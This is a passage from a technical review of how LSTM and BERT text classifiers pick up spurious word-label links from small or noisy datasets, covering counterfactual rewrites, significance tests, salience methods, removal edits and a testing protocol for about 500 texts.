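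In the same study, BERT may have picked up something other than meaning. Two independent experts labelled 100 sentences from the reports that BERT had partly trained on, and agreed with the official labels much less than BERT did (F1 of 45 compared with 61). On passages from new reports, the experts and BERT both scored 60. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need more context, which the passages gave them. BERT may instead have learned details specific to the original reports that went with certain themes. The two experts agreed only moderately with each other, so the official labels were partly a matter of judgement.

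### What happens when people reverse a review's opinion

The best evidence against the claim that simple recurrent models avoid these errors comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to reverse the opinion while changing as little else as possible. One rewrite changed the description of a scene in a sports film from "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The film is still a sports film, so a classifier that associates sports films with bad reviews will get the new version wrong.

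Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on 1,707 of the original reviews, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The LSTM was bidirectional, meaning it read each review forwards and backwards, and it learned its word vectors from scratch. ELMo is a pretrained model built from LSTMs, and they put another LSTM on top of it. The table shows accuracy on the original test reviews and on the rewritten versions.

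| Classifier | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 80.0 | 51.0 | 29.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 27.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 23.6 |
| ELMo with an LSTM | 81.9 | 66.7 | 15.2 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 5.2 |

The LSTM was only a little better than guessing on the rewritten reviews, and its drop was closer to that of the bag-of-words models than to BERT's. Pretraining seems to matter more than the type of network here, since ELMo is also recurrent and fell less. But with 3,400 original training reviews, ELMo and the ordinary LSTM both fell by about 21 points.

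Irrelevant words account for only part of the drop. Some workers reversed a review by suggesting sarcasm, for example by putting "deep" in quotation marks or by writing that something is supposed to be fantastic instead of that it is fantastic. A classifier that has rarely seen such phrases will get them wrong even if it ignores film genres entirely, and a pretrained encoder has a big advantage in understanding them.

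A second test comes closer to isolating irrelevant words. Kaushik and colleagues used the edits to identify which parts of each training review carried the opinion, then deleted those parts and kept the labels. The remaining text would have suited either label. They trained models on this text and tested them on complete original reviews. The LSTM was right 60.2% of the time, about the same as naive Bayes (59.1%) and the SVM (57.8%), while BERT (49.2%) and ELMo (50.3%) were at chance. The LSTM must have learned to predict the label from words in the remaining text, whereas BERT learned nothing that carried over to the complete reviews.

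This result is also imperfect evidence, because when two workers rewrote the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. The remaining text probably still contained some opinion words that a particular worker did not need to change, and the LSTM could have learned from those. Even so, it is difficult to see how a model that avoids irrelevant words would do better than BERT on this test.

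BERT makes these errors too. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,670 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of judging how two sentences relate. It correctly classified 72.2% of ordinary test pairs but only 39.7% of pairs in which workers had rewritten the first sentence to change the label, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Training on 500,000 pairs raised the two figures to 90.4% and 54.3%. They didn't test an LSTM on complete pairs, so the two models can't be compared on this task.

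### Training on both versions of each review

Rewriting the training reviews fixed much of the problem. Any word that the workers left unchanged, such as "horror", appears in both the original review and its rewrite with the opposite label, so it no longer predicts either label. The next table compares training on original reviews with training on a mix of originals and rewrites.

| Training reviews | LSTM, original | LSTM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
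|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 rewritten | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Training on the mix instead of the same number of original reviews raised the LSTM's accuracy on rewritten reviews by more than 32 points. Adding more original reviews helped much less. With 19,000 of them, the LSTM still misclassified about a third of the rewritten reviews, which suggests that its failure was not due only to having too few examples.

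Some of the gain may come from learning how crowd workers write, since a BERT model could tell original reviews from rewrites 77.3% of the time. But training on the mix also improved accuracy on texts that crowd workers had not edited. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon reviews and from 55.3% to 68.7% on tweets. BERT started much higher and gained about five points on the reviews and four on the tweets. Breaking the word–label links in the data therefore helped the recurrent model more, which suggests it had depended on them more.

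The rewriting took about five minutes per review and cost $0.65 each time. For a dataset of a thousand texts, this is fairly cheap.

### Why pretraining sometimes gives no protection

Pretrained encoders can still make these errors, although BERT did better on rewritten reviews. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why pretrained models are more robust in two tasks, natural language inference and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They conclude that the advantage comes from generalising well from a small number of minority examples. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch.

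This fits the experiment by Chew and colleagues, where the filtered reviews contained no exceptions for RoBERTa to learn from. It also means that pretraining helps least with the accidental links in a small dataset. A word perfectly linked to a label by chance has no minority examples, and a word in ten texts with a link as strong as that of "Spielberg" has less than one on average. If one does occur, a wrong label can easily spoil it.

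Tu and colleagues found no advantage for training from scratch, so in such cases a model trained from scratch should do about as badly as a pretrained one. They improved performance on the difficult examples by training the encoder on related tasks at the same time, which gave it more to generalise from.

### Which words the two models attach to a label

Only a few studies look at individual words in both models. One is *Evaluating interpretability of state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values*, a bachelor's project by Constantinescu, Liscio and Murukannaiah at Delft University of Technology. It used about 35,000 tweets labelled as non-moral or with any of ten moral values, such as loyalty, betrayal, fairness and cheating. The average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.50 for the LSTM, 0.57 for FastText (a fast, simple classifier) and 0.67 for BERT.

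The researchers then used LIME, a salience method that scores how much each word contributed to a prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. They found that the LSTM often seemed to tie a frequent word to one label and predict that label regardless of the rest of the tweet. For example, "traitor" always led to the label "degradation", even in tweets that the annotators had labelled "betrayal". BERT usually spread its weight over more words.

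For the sentence "we stand against all forms of injustice", BERT correctly predicted fairness, while the LSTM and FastText predicted cheating because of the single word "injustice".

In these errors, the LSTM based the label only on words that were relevant but insufficient. "Traitor" and "injustice" clearly relate to morality, but they aren't enough to determine the label on their own. The explanations that highlighted words with no moral content, such as "who", "at" and "the", came from FastText. This comparison is informal because the researchers read a selection of tweets and didn't count how often each model made each kind of error.

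BERT could also depend on one word. It labelled one tweet with both loyalty and care, but when the researchers removed the word "unification", it predicted care and non-moral instead, even though LIME's weights suggested that it would keep the loyalty label.

The detailed scores suggest one reason someone might think LSTMs make fewer such errors. Of the tweets that the LSTM labelled "loyalty", 82% were labelled correctly, compared with 75% for BERT. But the LSTM found only 49% of the loyalty tweets, while BERT found 68%. A developer who reads only the flagged tweets would see fewer mistakes from the LSTM simply because it flags fewer tweets.

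There may be no published study that trains both models on the same small, noisy dataset and then tests the same irrelevant words in each. The closest is probably *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), which presents a visualisation tool and describes how an expert used it to compare BERT with an LSTM on top of ELMo, both trained on SST-2 to classify film reviews.

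BERT's most important words were mostly common ones, such as "laughs" and "boring". The recurrent model relied more on rare words, such as "valiantly" and "amateurish". Those words do indicate sentiment, but the expert found that the model also treated "deceptively" as a sign of praise. This was apparently because the word had appeared near "amusing" and "gorgeous" in the training data. The recurrent model was very accurate on its training data but noticeably worse on new texts, and the expert attributed the difference to shortcuts like this one.

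This resembles what happened to "lighthouse" in the logistic regression example, but it is one expert's interpretation of one pair of models. SST-2 is also neither small nor especially noisy, and the LSTM used pretrained ELMo embeddings.

### Reasons an LSTM might still rely less on irrelevant words

A developer might still find that an LSTM made fewer of these errors than BERT on a particular dataset. Most of the possible explanations have little to do with recurrence.

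An LSTM might avoid these errors because it has fewer weights with which to fit the labels. The LSTM in the film-review experiment had roughly 40,000 weights in its recurrent layer and up to a million in its word vectors, compared with BERT's 110 million. That is still up to about 600 weights per training review, which is plenty for memorising. A shortcut also needs few weights. A bag-of-words model needs only one for "movie", and the linear model in that experiment did worse than the LSTM on rewritten reviews. To isolate the effect of size, one could train LSTMs with 15, 50 and 200 units on the same texts, with the same word vectors and stopping rule, and measure how much their predictions change when someone replaces an irrelevant word. Repeating the test on pretrained encoders of different sizes would show whether size has the same effect on them.

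A more promising explanation is how the models treat rare words. Developers often give an LSTM a limited vocabulary and replace every other word with a single "unknown" token. If "harbour" and "lighthouse" both become this token, the classifier can't learn about them separately, and because the token occurs under both labels, the training updates to it mostly cancel. In the earlier example of a dataset with 6,000 distinct words, dropping those that occur fewer than five times would remove about 4,800 and leave only about 20 that occur under just one label by chance. BERT instead splits unfamiliar words into pieces and keeps a vector for each piece, so it can still learn from them.

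This protection does nothing about common words like "book", and the rare words it removes would have affected few later predictions. It also removes rare words that do indicate the label, like "amateurish". If texts under one label contain more unusual names, the unknown token itself becomes spuriously associated with that label.

The film-review LSTM did replace rare words, but its vocabulary of 20,000 probably covered most of the words in the 1,707 reviews, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against this explanation. A proper test would be to train each model twice, once on the ordinary texts and once with the same rare words replaced by an unknown token. If the LSTM's advantage disappears when BERT is also trained on the edited texts, the vocabulary was responsible.

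Some LSTMs use pretrained word vectors that stay fixed during training. The vector for "movie" then can't move towards the one for "disappointing" as it did in RoBERTa. It also stays close to the vector for "film", which makes it harder for the model to learn a rule for one word and not the other. Chew and colleagues' results with a frozen encoder suggest that keeping the vectors fixed helps, but only partly.

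Fixed vectors can also be wrong for the task. Edwards and colleagues found that classifiers with general-purpose vectors misclassified a sentence about someone selling crack, while one with vectors learned from the incident reports classified it correctly. To separate the effect of freezing the vectors from the effect of the information in them, an experiment could train the same LSTM with random or pretrained vectors, either frozen or updated during training. If freezing is what helps, irrelevant words should affect both frozen versions less. If the information in the vectors is what helps, the pretrained versions should do better whether or not they are frozen.

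Stopping the LSTM's training sooner could also make a difference, but in the film-review experiment the LSTM did much worse than BERT under the same stopping rule, with at most 20 passes through the data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, cite findings that LSTMs memorise wrong labels sooner than BERT does, so an LSTM probably needs early stopping more. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* likewise concludes that the exact stopping point matters less for pretrained models.

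That conclusion comes from experiments with random noise. *NoiseBench* (2024) studied label errors made by crowd workers, keyword-style rules and language models when marking names in text, and reports that pretrained models memorised these errors immediately. With such errors, there may be no good moment to stop training. To test this explanation, one could save both models at regular intervals during training, then compare how irrelevant words affect their predictions at points where they have memorised the same share of wrong labels.

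Finally, the LSTM may look good because the encoder was badly trained. This is the most likely explanation for Ezen-Can's result. Noise can make the problem worse. Yuan and colleagues found that an ordinary BERT classified 92.98% of film reviews correctly after training on clean labels, 84.44% with 20% random noise and 64.92% with 40%. A developer who saw only the last figure might reasonably choose another model. Ruling this out on the chatbot data would first require reproducing the 96.9% that Larson and colleagues got from BERT. Both models should then get the same number of trial settings and at least ten runs with different random seeds, and the report should include the failed runs.

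A direct comparison would combine these precautions. Both kinds of model learn shortcuts that researchers plant in the training texts, so the open question is how they differ on weaker links that arise by chance. One could take about 1,000 texts with reliable labels, change a fifth of the labels at random, and list irrelevant words that happen to occur mostly under one label. After training both models many times, one would replace each listed word in new texts and record the average change in the predicted probability. Counting only changes in the predicted label would be misleading, because a model with low confidence on most texts will switch labels more easily whichever word one replaces.

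## How to find suspect words and test whether a classifier uses them

Developers can list suspect words by counting how often each word appears with each label, although the usual statistical test misses most of the accidental associations in a small dataset. Someone then has to decide which of the listed words are irrelevant to the label. Replacing those words in texts and checking whether the predictions change can show whether the classifier relies on them.

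### Ranking words by their link to the label

Gardner and colleagues rank words by a z-statistic, which measures how far a word's labels depart from what chance would usually produce. Let *n* be the number of texts containing the word, *p̂* the share of those texts that have a given label, and *p*₀ the share one would expect if the word and the label were unrelated. Then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

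When the two labels are equally common, *p*₀ is one half and the formula simplifies to (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of texts containing the word under each label. The table gives its value for the two words from the logistic regression example and for "film", which occurs in 400 reviews in this example.

| Word | Positive texts | Negative texts | Share positive | *z* |
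|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 5 | 0 | 100% | 2.24 |
| enjoyable | 24 | 6 | 80% | 3.29 |
| film | 245 | 155 | 61% | 4.50 |

Ranking the words by pointwise mutual information would reverse this order, because with balanced labels that measure depends only on the share of a word's examples that have the label. The z-statistic also depends on how often the word appears, so it favours common words that lean slightly towards one label.

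Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The words with the highest *z* were ones that a person looking for suspicious words would probably have skipped. The top words for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the top word for entailment was "there".

Gardner and colleagues then checked whether such words influence a fine-tuned encoder. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, gave the model each word alone, and compared the average probability it assigned to that label. On SNLI, the probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-*z* words, depending on the label. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that single-word inputs are very unnatural, so these figures may not hold for whole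 sentences.

### What the test misses in a small dataset

A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to one unrelated word in 20, so testing 2,000 words could produce about 100 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues avoid this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. For 2,000 words, the level becomes 0.000025, and *z* must be above about 4.2 or below about −4.2. Of the three words in the table, only "film" meets this threshold.

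The z-statistic relies on an approximation that works poorly for rare words. An exact test calculates the probability directly, treating each label as a coin flip. As before, an unrelated word in *n* texts appears under only one label with probability 2 × 0.5^*n*. This falls below the 0.000025 threshold only when *n* is at least 17, so the exact test cannot flag a word that occurs in fewer than 17 texts, even if they all have the same label. A word that appears under both labels must occur in more texts to be flagged.

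| Share of the word's texts with one label | Texts needed to flag the word |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17 |
| 90% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 440 |

If Zipf's law held exactly, only one distinct word in 17 would occur that often, so the test could flag at most about 350 of the 6,000 distinct words in the earlier example. Most of the words perfectly linked to a label by chance in that dataset appear in two to ten texts, so the test would miss nearly all of them.

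Testing fewer words helps only a little. With 100 words, a perfect predictor still has to occur in at least 12 texts to pass. "Harbour" would fail even if it were the only word tested, because an unrelated word that occurs in five texts has a 6.25% chance of all five having the same label.

A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words instead of the chance of any false alarm. Its p-value cut-off depends on how many words pass. If the limit is 5% and 40 of 2,000 words pass, the cut-off is 0.001, and a word that always occurs with the same label must appear in at least 11 texts to be flagged.

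Whatever correction is applied, significance tests are meant to dismiss links that chance could easily have produced, and the accidental links in a small dataset are of that kind. But training increases the weight of "harbour" whether or not its link is due to chance. A significance test is therefore useful for finding links that come from how the texts were collected, such as "football" in the abuse data. To find accidental links, a developer can rank words by *z* but should also check words below the significance cut-off.

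In a very large dataset, by contrast, the test flags even words that are almost useless for predicting the label. A word that has the same label in 51% of its texts passes the corrected test once it occurs in about 44,000 texts. A high *z* is good evidence that a link is not due to chance, but it doesn't measure how strong the link is.

### Separating spurious words from genuine ones

Genuine words like "enjoyable" would be near the top of any such ranking, so the next step is to remove them. Wang and Culotta tried to automate this by checking whether other words in the same context lead to the same label.

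One method starts with the words that have the largest weights in a linear classifier. For each sentence containing one of these words, it takes up to five words on either side and uses BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence without the word. It then compares the labels of the two sentences. For example, "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" affects the sentiment. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of Kevin", and both come from positive sentences, so "Spielberg" apparently doesn't affect the sentiment.

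If *y*ₛ is the label of a sentence, +1 or −1, and *y*ₛ* the label of its match, the estimated effect of a word that occurs in *N* sentences is

τ = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₛ − *y*ₛ*).

The effect, τ, is 2 if every sentence with the word is positive and every match is negative, and 0 if each sentence has the same label as its match. A poor match is weak evidence about the word, so Wang and Culotta combine τ with measures of how similar the contexts are. They feed these measures and τ into a small classifier trained on words that people have marked as spurious or genuine.

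They say 200 to 300 labelled words are enough, though their two toxicity datasets had fewer. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that the word classifier ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one. For the last column, they trained the word classifier on words from the other dataset for the same task.

| Dataset | Labelled words | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset |
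|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Book reviews | 219 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 113 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Tweets, toxic or not | 117 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

An AUC of 0.66 means the classifier ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order. That is accurate enough for deciding which words to look at first, but not for removing words automatically.

The method is also least reliable where accidental links are most common. In datasets of about 6,800 to 20,000 texts, Wang and Culotta found that many mistakes involved genuine words that occurred too rarely to have a good match. Wrong labels weaken the signal further. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the average difference between the labels of a sentence and its match shrinks by 40%.

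For a dataset of a few hundred texts, having people read the whole list is probably easier. Training the word classifier requires more than a hundred hand-labelled words anyway, and a small dataset won't have many more suspects than that. The results in the last column matter more to someone with several datasets, because they suggest that labelling the words in one dataset can help with the next.

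Words like "not" belong in their own category on the list. They are relevant to the label but don't determine it alone, so a test that replaces them has to work differently from one that replaces irrelevant words.

### Using salience methods to see what the model used

Counting shows which words a classifier could have learned to rely on. People commonly use salience methods such as LIME to check which ones it did rely on. These methods can also find suspect words that counting missed, as can the neighbourhood scores and attention entropy described earlier.

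Methods for ranking words by their importance to a classifier often disagree. In one film-review sentence, one popular method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word for BERT, while two others ranked it as the least important. These rankings would not help a developer check whether actors' names were influencing the classifier.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested the methods on models that they knew relied on particular words. They copied some texts from a dataset, inserted invented tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to those tokens. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut:

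- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They did this for two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, and trained both an LSTM and BERT on each version. On test texts where only the planted tokens could reveal the label, every LSTM was at least 99.8% accurate and every BERT model at least 99.7%. The same architectures trained without the planted tokens performed at chance. So the models must have learned the shortcuts almost perfectly, and neither the LSTM's recurrence nor BERT's pretraining prevented it.

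The shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points, so a standard test would not have revealed them.

The researchers compared four types of salience method. Each starts from the model's output *f* and the vector *x*ᵢ of each token:

- **Gradient length** measures how strongly *f* reacts to small changes in *x*ᵢ. The gradient is a list of numbers, and the score is its length.
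- **Gradient times input** multiplies the gradient by *x*ᵢ, number by number, and adds up the results.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
- **LIME** hides random words many times and fits a linear model to the changes in *f*.

The table shows the percentage of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting one token per text for the first shortcut and two for the others. The ranges cover the datasets and shortcuts. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME come from some of the better settings.

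| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 37–100 | 50–56 | 99 | 87–100 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 35–92 | 29–59 | 31–58 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 71–87 | 69–99 | 47–71 |
| LIME | 100 | 66–85 | 98–100 | 59–88 |

Gradient length worked best for BERT but was often much worse than the other methods for the LSTM. Gradient times input found every planted token for the LSTM but fewer than 60% of them for BERT. Someone who used the same method on both models could easily conclude that one of them did not use the planted tokens.

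Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length lowered the share of planted tokens found to between 34% and 46%. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why other researchers who used averages had found only 12% to 13% of the single tokens planted in film reviews.

Each model was trained only once, so small differences in the table don't mean much. The planted tokens were also perfect predictors that never occurred in the original texts, so a method that finds them might still miss a weak link between "harbour" and praise.

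Salience scores also can't separate spurious words from genuine ones. *DBR* (2025), a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, treats the words with the highest integrated-gradient scores in each text as shortcuts. In a favourable review, "excellent" would often be one of them, even though it is a genuine sign of the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a more targeted approach, which first identifies the parts of the attention mechanism that react to a shortcut, then calculates how much each word contributes through those parts.

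A developer can choose a method by repeating the planting experiment on their own model and data. To find suspect words, they can then run that method on many texts and count how often each word ranks near the top, since the highlights in a single text are weak evidence of whether the classifier uses a word.

### Removing a suspect pattern from the text

A more direct test is to make a counterfactual edit and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines such edits with an automated search for suspicious patterns and applies this method to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, another large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

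The researchers first give a language model, GPT-4o, small batches of training examples without labels and ask it to propose superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so a computer can check every example. The researchers got 625 proposals from 5,000 sentence pairs and cut them to 172 by removing duplicates and faulty code.

The researchers then tested whether each pattern was linked to a label. A pattern had to pass an exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction on 70% of the examples, and pass again on the remaining 30%. Its odds ratio (the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it) had to be at least 1.5. After further filtering, they kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

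A quick check of each classifier then used examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label associated with it. A classifier that relies on the pattern should predict that label unusually often on these examples. Both models did so for all ten patterns. This suggests that they rely on the patterns, but these examples may differ from the rest in other ways.

For the final test, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still applied. The effect of the pattern on one example is

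Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text),

where *p* is the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that a classifier used a pattern if removing it lowered this probability by more than 3 points on average and the drop was significant at the 1% level.

This editing method also works for insufficient words like "not". If the edit removes the negation without changing the correct label, a good classifier's prediction should stay the same.

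The drops in the table are averages over three training runs and apparently refer to BERT. The last two columns show whether the classifier used the pattern, and the verdicts were the same in all three runs.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average drop | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | 106 | yes | yes |
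| More than 50% shared words | entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 | 188 | yes | yes |
| More than 40% shared words, by a stricter measure | entailment | 3.1 | 11.4 | 141 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | 421 | yes | yes |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 | 152 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | 93 | yes | yes |
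| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | 78 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | 75 | yes | no |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | 47 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27 | no | no |

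Six patterns affected both models, and three affected only BERT. For those three, RoBERTa's average drops were below 3 points in every run. RoBERTa therefore seems less sensitive than BERT to some combinations involving negation, though not to negation in general.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is surely true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it. The average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns they accepted. The main difference is that this test had only 27 edited pairs. They calculate that a test of this size would detect an effect like the one they observed only 34% of the time, and the chance is lower still at the 1% level. They still argue that the pattern is probably unused, because the effect was small relative to its variation. But the effect of negation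 was even smaller relative to its variation, and it passed because it had 421 pairs.

The agreement between the three runs adds little evidence. All three used the same patterns and edited texts, so repeating the training couldn't make up for having too few edits.

### What removal edits can and cannot establish

A person checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. One complete search for patterns and edits cost about $10.

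However, an edit can't remove one pattern while keeping everything else fixed. When several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o usually removed them all, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. In a dataset of online comments, removing interjections together with other patterns lowered BERT's probability for the toxic label by 24 points. Removing only the interjections had no significant effect.

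The presence of insults such as "idiot" had the largest drop of any pattern in that dataset, 67 points, but insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic. The test can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person has to decide whether it should.

The results on film reviews show how easy it is to misread an edit test. Every pattern that survived the search on these reviews was a list of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent". Removing the words without changing the opinion lowered the probability of the linked label by less than one point on average, and none of the effects were significant. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the model has learned to ignore these patterns. A simpler explanation is that the edits replaced one expression of praise with another, and BERT recognised both. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but the model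 almost certainly uses opinion words to judge reviews. The experiment used only one training run.

The search isn't suited to finding accidental links in small datasets. It kept the patterns with the strongest combination of odds ratio, accuracy and frequency, and for film reviews these were all genuine, so a name like "Spielberg" never reached the editing stage. To test such words, a developer has to add them to the list by hand.

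### Making two features compete

A removal edit tests a classifier that already exists. A two-by-two design instead measures which of two features a training method prefers when both fit the training data perfectly. For the book and movie reviews, the four combinations would be:

| | Mentions a book | Mentions a movie |
|---|---|---|
| **Praise** | training text, labelled positive | kept for testing |
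| **Complaint** | kept for testing | training text, labelled negative |

In the training texts, "book" and praise always go together, so the classifier can follow either. Praised movies and criticised books can be used to test which. If the classifier labels the praised movies positive and the criticised books negative, it follows the opinion; if it does the reverse, it follows the word. Chew and colleagues' filtered reviews created a similar conflict between word and opinion.

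One can measure this with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability for the positive label. Suppose the average log-odds are −2 for praised movies and +1 for criticised books. The score for opinion against the spurious word is half the difference, (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5. The negative sign means that the spurious word affected the predictions more than the opinion did.

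With many features, one can give each a strength *S* so that the score for feature A against feature B is approximately *S*(A) − *S*(B), just as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game they haven't played. If opinion had a strength of 4 and the choice between "book" and "movie" had a strength of 5.5, the predicted score for opinion against that choice would be −1.5. Opinion should still beat a feature with a strength of 2.

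Informal experiments from August 2026 suggest that such ratings predict which feature wins in most new pairs, at least for one small language model. Features present throughout a text, such as its language, were strong, while features such as lying were weak. When two features had similar strengths, the fine-tuned model often gave nearly every text the same label, and repeating the training sometimes changed which feature won.

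These findings are tentative. Language models wrote most of the test passages and ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, though they expect the overall picture to be right.

The design also exaggerates the problem because the training texts contain no minority examples. It helps identify which spurious features are dangerous, but it can't show how much an existing classifier relies on them.

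### A protocol for about 500 texts

For a dataset of about 500 texts with two equally common labels, a developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Count how many texts under each label contain each word. Keep the words that occur in at least five texts and have a *z* above 2 in either direction. With 6,000 distinct words, this leaves about 50 unrelated words along with the genuine ones.
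2. Have two people mark each word as irrelevant, insufficient or genuine. Pick the 20 irrelevant words with the largest difference between their two counts.
3. Relabel every text that contains one of these 20 words.
4. Train the classifier at least ten times with different random seeds.
5. Replace each of the 20 words in new texts with another word that fits, and record how the predicted probability changes.
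6. Do the same with irrelevant words that are about as common but evenly split between the labels.

The last step is necessary because almost any edit changes the classifier's output a little. Only the difference between the effect of editing the suspect words and the effect of editing the evenly split words is evidence of a learned link.

Relabelling takes little time because most of the words are rare, and correcting even one label can change a word's *z* considerably. Suppose "harbour" occurs in seven positive texts and one negative one, so *z* is 2.1. If one of the positive labels is wrong, *z* falls to 1.4 and the number of minority examples doubles. Whoever relabels the texts shouldn't see the old labels, and hiding the suspect word also helps, in case it influenced the first annotator.

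The developer should relabel all the texts containing the word, not only the exceptions. Relabeling only the exceptions can remove minority examples but never add any, so the link can only get stronger. The developer should also relabel about 50 texts without any of the suspect words. If errors are much more common in texts with a particular word than in these, and mostly go in the same direction, the noise probably depends on that word.

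An existing classifier learned from the old labels, so tests of that classifier should still include words whose link to a label disappears after relabelling.

The edited texts should be new ones. A word that occurs in eight training texts provides at most eight pairs, and the classifier may have memorised those texts. Fortunately, the new texts don't need labels, since replacing an irrelevant word should leave the prediction unchanged whatever the right answer is. If too few new texts contain the word, the developer can insert it where it fits. (The opposite kind of edit, which changes the right answer and keeps the suspect word, does need new labels. Contrast sets for moral judgements work this way.)

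The number of pairs needed depends on how much the effect varies from text to text. If *d* is the average change divided by its standard deviation, a test needs about 7.8/*d*² pairs at the 5% level, or 11.7/*d*² at the 1% level, to detect the effect 80% of the time. Judging from the figures for BERT in *UNMASK*, the standard deviation is roughly 17 to 40 points, depending on the pattern. The table is based on 25 points, about the median.

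| Average change in probability | Pairs needed at the 5% level | Pairs needed at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | about 25 | about 35 |
| 10 points | about 50 | about 75 |
| 5 points | about 200 | about 300 |
| 3 points | about 550 | about 800 |

By the same calculation, the pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava rejected would have needed about 120 pairs instead of 27. With a Bonferroni correction for testing 20 words, detecting a 10-point change for any one word takes about 100 pairs. If that is too many, the developer can use ten pairs per word and test the average effect of all 20 words, treating each word as one observation. This shows whether the classifier relies on accidental links in general, but not which ones.

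More training runs can't replace more pairs, but they show how much the classifier's reliance on a word varies from run to run. The developer should average each pair's change over the ten runs before testing for significance, and also report the average change in each run. If removing a word lowers the probability by 30 percentage points in three runs and does nothing in the other seven, the overall average is 9 points. That average alone wouldn't show that the developer has a three in ten chance of ending up with a classifier that relies heavily on the word.

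Probabilities can also obscure a word's effect when the classifier is very confident. Removing a word that contributes 2 to the log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 12%, but one of 99.3% only to 95.3%. Recording the change in log-odds too, or choosing texts on which the classifier is unsure, makes such effects easier to see.

A result near zero can rule out a large effect, but the classifier could still rely on the word enough to change its decision on borderline texts. With 50 pairs and a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction.

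## Errors of this kind in safety labelling

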